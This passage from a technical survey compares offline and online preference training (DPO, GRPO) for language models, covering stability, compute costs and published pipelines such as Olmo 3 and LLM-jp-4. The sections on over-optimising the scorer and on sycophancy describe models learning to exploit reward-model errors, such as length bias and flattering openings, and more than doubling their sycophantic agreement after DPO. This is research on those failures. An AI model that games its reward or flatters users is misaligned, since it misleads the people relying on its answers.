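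One proposed explanation is that the error from stale samples grows as the weights move further from their values at the last refresh. If this error keeps pushing the weights in the direction they are already moving, the drift can sustain itself from one refresh to the next. It shows up as an abrupt drop in verifier reward, which may follow a long period of improvement.

A lower learning rate may only postpone the collapse. Among the runs that failed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. If half the learning rate were still above the stable limit, a run that had collapsed after 500 updates would last about 1,000, so a trial of 800 updates would end before the collapse and look safe. Runs with Qwen3-8B at $S=16$ supported this relationship, with different constants. Song and colleagues recommend finding the limits with a coarse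 set of trial runs, then checking the chosen setting over the full planned length.

The delays that different methods tolerated can't be compared directly, because the learning rates and models differed:

| Method and study | Delay tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, mathematics (Lanchantin and colleagues) | refresh every 100 updates | matched fully online training |
| DPO, chat (Lanchantin and colleagues) | refresh every 10; every 100 | close to online; unstable |
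| GRPO, mathematics (Liu and colleagues) | refresh every 64 updates | worse than fresh samples |
| Humanline GRPO, mathematics (Liu and colleagues) | refresh every 64 updates | matched fresh samples |
| Asynchronous reinforcement learning (*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*) | responses up to 8 updates old | slower early learning |
| GRPO (Song and colleagues) | several refresh intervals | stable if the learning rate is low enough for the interval |

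### Sampling and training copies that disagree

Even with no delay, the copy of the model that generates responses and the copy being trained may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Developers often run the two copies in different software, and small rounding differences add up. If the copies differed by 0.1 per cent on every token in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token response would differ by a factor of 2.7. Random differences of that size would mostly cancel, leaving a typical gap of about 3 per cent.

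This mismatch affects GRPO because its probability ratio compares the current weights with the policy that sampled the response. At the first update, the ratio should be exactly one, but it may already be higher or lower. The DPO loss contains no sampling probability, so the mismatch affects only which responses enter the data. A developer can check for the mismatch by computing the same tokens' probabilities with the sampling and training copies of the model and tracking the difference during training.

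*Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that this divergence grows as samples get older and that GRPO-style clipping with a fixed range becomes unreliable. A narrow range for every token would slow learning from good data, while a wide one would let the stalest tokens change as much as the freshest. The paper therefore narrows the range only for very stale tokens, and only on the side where an update would increase the divergence. For example, if the normal range is 0.8 to 1.2, a stale token with a positive advantage might stop contributing to the update when its probability ratio reaches 1.1.

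### Over-optimising the scorer

A stable run can still make the model worse if the scorer has errors to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised against the second model, and tracked the gold score. Optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can lower true quality, and they measured this both for reinforcement learning and for picking the highest-scoring of $n$ samples. Choosing the best response in a group is the same kind of selection, so it somewhat favours responses the scorer overrates, even before training starts.

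On-policy training draws fresh samples, so it can keep finding responses that the scorer overrates. If a scorer overrates answers that open with praise for the question, training makes such openings more common, and later groups contain more of them to reinforce. Once every response has the same opening, the error no longer creates score differences within a group, so training stops reinforcing it.

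Length has no such stopping point, because the model can nearly always write a longer answer. Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses in their chat runs generally grew longer under online and semi-online training, which they attribute to the reward model's bias towards length. They chose checkpoints by a length-corrected score, which helps avoid the worst checkpoints but doesn't change the training signal. They also mention using a less biased reward model or adding a length penalty to the loss.

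With fixed pairs, the model can't discover new scoring errors in this way, but the errors already in the labels remain. If the scorer once preferred a response for its flattering opening, training on that pair reinforces the preference on every pass, and no later score can correct it. The model can also become much more flattering than any stored example, as the decline in Rafailov and colleagues' runs suggests. Tang and colleagues saw win rates rise and then fall as divergence increased under both offline and online training, so both methods need an independent check. In an online run, people or a different scorer can grade a sample of new responses during training, and the run can be stopped when the training score rises but their grades do not. An offline run may have no training score on new responses, so the decision to stop has to be based on the independent grades.

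## Cost, and how published pipelines combine the two

When responses are long, generating them takes much more computing time than training on them. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a fully open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version of GRPO, using 20 eight-GPU machines to generate responses and 8 to update the weights. The training machines still spent 75 per cent of their time waiting for data. The team estimates that generation took about 5 times as much compute as training for this model and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one. The factor of 5 is rough, since 20 machines generating and 8 training a quarter of the time would give a factor of 10. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose model didn't write long reasoning traces, used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation.

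### What each step costs

A GPU generates a response one token at a time, but in training it can process all the response's tokens together. In a benchmark of the Olmo 3 system, generation used about 1 per cent of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity, while pretraining used more than 40 per cent.

The compute needed for scoring depends on the scorer. A verifier for mathematics needs almost none, a reward model has to read each response once, and a judge model also has to write text. Scoring code requires running it, and Ettinger and colleagues sent their tests to a cloud service so that running them wouldn't hold up training.

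In each training pass, DPO with one pair per prompt processes two responses, while GRPO processes the whole group. DPO also needs each response's probability under the reference model, which adds about a third to the arithmetic of a training pass. GRPO needs these probabilities only if the recipe has a KL penalty.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model with Adam typically takes about 112 gigabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state. A frozen reference model adds about 14 gigabytes. On-policy training adds another 14 for the copy that generates responses, plus space for unfinished responses and any reward model. In offline training, the developer can load the sampler, the scorer and the trainer one at a time. Computing a loss over a whole group takes still more memory, unless the developer does it in two passes, as in *GroupDPO*.

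Waiting comes mostly from differences in response length. Olmo 3's responses averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. If all the responses in a batch start together and the system waits for the longest, up to 54 per cent of the generation capacity is wasted. Ettinger and colleagues start a new response whenever one finishes, and they load new weights into the generating machines without stopping unfinished responses. Together with better scheduling, these changes raised throughput from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. The drawback is that parts of the same response may come from different versions of the model.

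### A budget for 10,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, samples eight responses to each, and makes three passes over the prompts. At 100 prompts per update, this takes 300 updates. A reward model scores the responses, and the best and worst responses in each group form one preference pair.

| Method | Generated | Scored | Trained on, over three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 80,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 (20,000 different responses) |
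| Semi-online or on-policy DPO | 240,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| GRPO | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Offline DPO, all-pairs loss | 80,000 | 80,000 | 240,000 |

Offline DPO saves sampling only because it trains on the same responses three times. With a single pass, GRPO would also generate 80,000 responses. The refresh interval $s$ doesn't change the totals, as long as each prompt gets a new group on every visit. It changes how many responses the developer can generate at once, which is 800 at $s=1$, 8,000 at $s=10$ and 80,000 at $s=100$.

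How much these differences matter depends on $g$, the GPU time needed to generate a response divided by the GPU time needed to train on it once. The values 5 and 14 come from the Olmo 3 estimates. The value 0.25 would match the GPU split used by Lanchantin and colleagues if both sets of GPUs were equally busy during GRPO, which is a guess. The table shows total GPU time in units of one training pass on one response, excluding scoring and the reference model.

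| Method | $g=0.25$ | $g=5$ | $g=14$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 80,000 | 460,000 | 1,180,000 |
| Semi-online or on-policy DPO | 120,000 | 1,260,000 | 3,420,000 |
| GRPO | 300,000 | 1,440,000 | 3,600,000 |

With short responses, GRPO costs 2.5 times as much as semi-online DPO, which trains on pairs. With long reasoning, the difference shrinks to between 5 and 14 per cent, because both methods must generate the same 240,000 responses. Someone who has already generated a group of long responses therefore saves little by discarding six of them and training on the remaining pair.

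With right/wrong scores, only mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong responses, provide a training signal. If half of the groups are mixed, the offline run has 5,000 pairs, and GRPO gets a signal from 120,000 of its 240,000 responses. Keeping 100 mixed groups in every on-policy update would take about 480,000 responses. An offline developer can identify the prompts that yield no pair in the first pass and leave them out of later ones. In an on-policy run, a prompt that yields no mixed group in the first pass may yield one in the second, so the developer has to either keep sampling it or accept losing it.

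The budget also covers only one run, and most developers need several to choose a learning rate. Four offline runs can share the same 80,000 responses, while four GRPO runs generate 960,000. At $g=5$, the offline runs take 640,000 units in total and the GRPO runs take 5.76 million, which is 9 times as much, compared with 3 times for a single run.

### What can be stored and what can run in parallel

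At four bytes per token, 80,000 responses of Olmo 3's average length take up less than 5 gigabytes, so they cost little to store. The developer can store the scores with them, and the reference model's log-probabilities too if that model stays fixed. The developer can later form pairs by a different rule or rescore the responses with a better judge, without generating new text.

NVIDIA's *Offline Training (SFT/DPO)*, an experimental tutorial for its agent-training software, recommends training on stored responses for developers who have limited compute or want reproducible results, but it doesn't measure either advantage. Its example code filters in the wrong order for preference pairs, removing every response that failed or scored below 0.7 before it forms pairs. With right/wrong scores, all the remaining responses have the same score, so no pair meets the required gap of 0.1. Filtering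 should come after pairing, or apply only to the chosen response.

Developers who train on-policy can also reuse some responses. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a 1-billion-parameter model for mathematics whose last stage of reinforcement learning uses a value model, which predicts the final score from an unfinished response. They trained the value model for 225 updates on responses from older versions of the policy while the current policy generated new ones, and for another 276 updates on the new responses.

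For the policy itself, they reduce the time spent on sampling by making between 7 and 19 updates for each version of the model that generates responses. The longest responses in a large set determine how long the set takes to generate, so generating more responses in parallel adds little time if there are GPUs to spare. While the trainer works through one set, the system generates the next. Training on each group as soon as it was complete would have been faster, but they decided against it because it could favour short responses, as a strict limit on the age of responses could, and also easier problems.

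### Long agent tasks

An agent that uses tools may spend much of an episode waiting for a web page or a test run, and episodes vary greatly in length. Suppose the longest episode in each batch takes an hour. Strict on-policy training with 300 updates then spends at least 300 hours (12.5 days) waiting for episodes, however many GPUs the developer has. With enough machines, refreshing the samples every 100 updates reduces the minimum to three hours, and offline training reduces it to one. Asynchronous generation also shortens the wait, within the limits on stale samples described earlier.

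Stored episodes also already contain the tool outputs, so training on them doesn't require running the tools again. But they record only the results of the old policy's actions. If the new policy opens a different file or buys a different product, there is no stored output for that action. The two episodes in a pair may also differ from the first action onwards, and a single preference between them doesn't identify which step made one better.

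### LLM-jp-4: scored groups without reinforcement learning

The published pipelines that follow come from open projects, and they don't show what developers who keep their methods private do. One of them uses almost exactly the offline recipe discussed so far. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, trained two models for Japanese and English, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, they built preference pairs in four steps:

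1. The fine-tuned model generates four responses per prompt.

2. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, scores each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10, or for safety from 1 to 5 on safety prompts.

3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If several share the lowest score, up to two of them become rejected responses, each in its own pair.

4. Filters remove pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. A helpfulness pair also needs a chosen score above 6 and a gap of at least 2, and a safety pair needs a chosen score above 3 and a gap of at least 1.

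Requiring a minimum score for the chosen response excludes pairs in which even the better response is poor. The rule for ties gives more weight to prompts on which the model usually does badly. For example, scores of 9, 4, 4 and 4 give two pairs, while 9, 9, 9 and 4 give one.

The recipe produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Each model generated its own pairs, so they matched the policy at the start of training, but the team had to sample twice. Prompts yielded fewer pairs when the model reasoned for longer. On one set of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 2,251 pairs at low reasoning effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. More reasoning may have made the answers more uniformly correct, although length limits could also have removed some pairs.

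Training took two passes, about 1,200 updates for the smaller model, with $\beta=0.5$. The team padded every response to 64,000 tokens. For the smaller model, this came to about 40 billion token positions, nearly four times the 10.8 billion tokens of its fine-tuning stage. Batching responses of similar length would have avoided much of the padding.

The team used no reinforcement learning. They compared the finished models with earlier LLM-jp models and other developers' models, so the scores don't show how much DPO added or whether reinforcement learning would have added more.

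### Olmo 3: DPO before reinforcement learning

Olmo 3's reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response to each of 200,000 prompts, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. This method, called delta learning, comes from earlier work by Geng and colleagues. It needs only two responses per prompt and no scorer, because the stronger model's response is always the chosen one. Ettinger and colleagues adopted it partly because too few models with visible reasoning were available to form the varied pool that their earlier judge-based method required.

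They tested whether the contrast matters by also fine-tuning directly on the chosen responses. This lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Pan and colleagues had found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered most, but here the model had already learned from better examples than Qwen3 32B's. Copying those responses apparently could not improve it further, though it could still learn from how they differed from the rejected ones.

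A second test covers the training stages. Each row is one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, and the runs that include reinforcement learning use 1,000 updates of it. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Stages after pretraining | Average | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
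| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Adding DPO before reinforcement learning raised the final average by 2.2 points. This supports keeping the DPO stage but doesn't show which stage should come first, since no run used DPO after reinforcement learning. The run with both stages also had more training and a second source of data. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the 2.2 points is noise.

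The two stages improved different abilities. DPO helped most with mathematics and code but slightly lowered IFEval scores, and reinforcement learning then raised IFEval by 6.4 points. Reinforcement learning also raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 62.7 to 64.2, while AIME 2024 and the code benchmarks fell slightly. Ettinger and colleagues also found that the DPO model solved more AIME problems at least once when given up to 32 attempts. This would make it a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs an occasional right answer to learn from.

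In the 32-billion-parameter model for ordinary chat, reinforcement learning reversed part of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval but further improved accuracy on AIME 2024. The AlpacaEval win rate was 42.2 per cent after fine-tuning, 69.7 after DPO and 59.8 after reinforcement learning. AIME accuracy at the same stages was 12.7, 35.2 and 67.8 per cent.

DPO used far less compute than reinforcement learning. A full sweep of learning rates for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 18 hours. Each run used 64 GPUs, so it took at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first round of reinforcement learning lasted about five days, and the team later extended it by 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to generate the preference pairs.

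### Doubts about pairs from a strong and a weak model

Labelling pairs by which model wrote each response carries a risk, because the trained model can learn any difference between the two writers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined an Olmo 3 DPO dataset with 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs labelled by a GPT judge and 10,000 from longer conversations. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user to please them) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning, so a later stage doesn't necessarily correct what an earlier one taught. Training only on the judged pairs led to a lower rate than training only on the delta-learning pairs.

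The gains may not carry over to other pairs of models either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports consistently weak results from using several pairs of models to regenerate the responses in a preference dataset for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

### Pipelines that kept, dropped or switched the stage

Prignano and colleagues kept a short DPO stage in *Limite 1B*. They first trained the model to imitate 5.5 million solutions by a larger model, then ran 140 DPO updates on the mathematics pairs from Olmo 3's dataset. Three runs of reinforcement learning followed, with 461 updates in total and two short fine-tuning stages before the last run. They say they chose the overall design so the model would learn as much as possible from few samples, which is a stated preference, not a measured effect of DPO. Their reason for the later fine-tuning stages is closer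 to an observation, since reinforcement learning eventually became unstable at their high learning rates and the reward had stopped rising by the end of the second run.

*Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) reports dropping the offline preference stage after testing it. The project trained a shopping agent on a stronger model's episodes, then applied KTO, a loss for single responses labelled good or bad. The agent solved 32 of 75 test problems both before and after KTO, and a second KTO setting made it worse. The project discarded the KTO model and started reinforcement learning from the earlier checkpoint. The decision was based on a measurement, but the evidence is weak because a score on 75 problems has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. The labelled episodes also came from the stronger model, so the result is little evidence about pairs sampled from the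 agent itself.

*StatLLaMA* (2026) switched from GRPO to DPO when training a model specialised in statistics, and describes DPO as avoiding a separate reward model and complex updates. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, DPO scored 57.9, 40.1 and 40.3 on three benchmarks. One GRPO version scored 55.4, 40.1 and 39.9, and the other scored 57.2, 40.1 and 35.3. DPO did at least as well on every benchmark, but its lead over the better GRPO score was always less than a point. The best overall model also used DPO, but it started from a different fine-tuned checkpoint, so its scores can't be used to compare the two methods.
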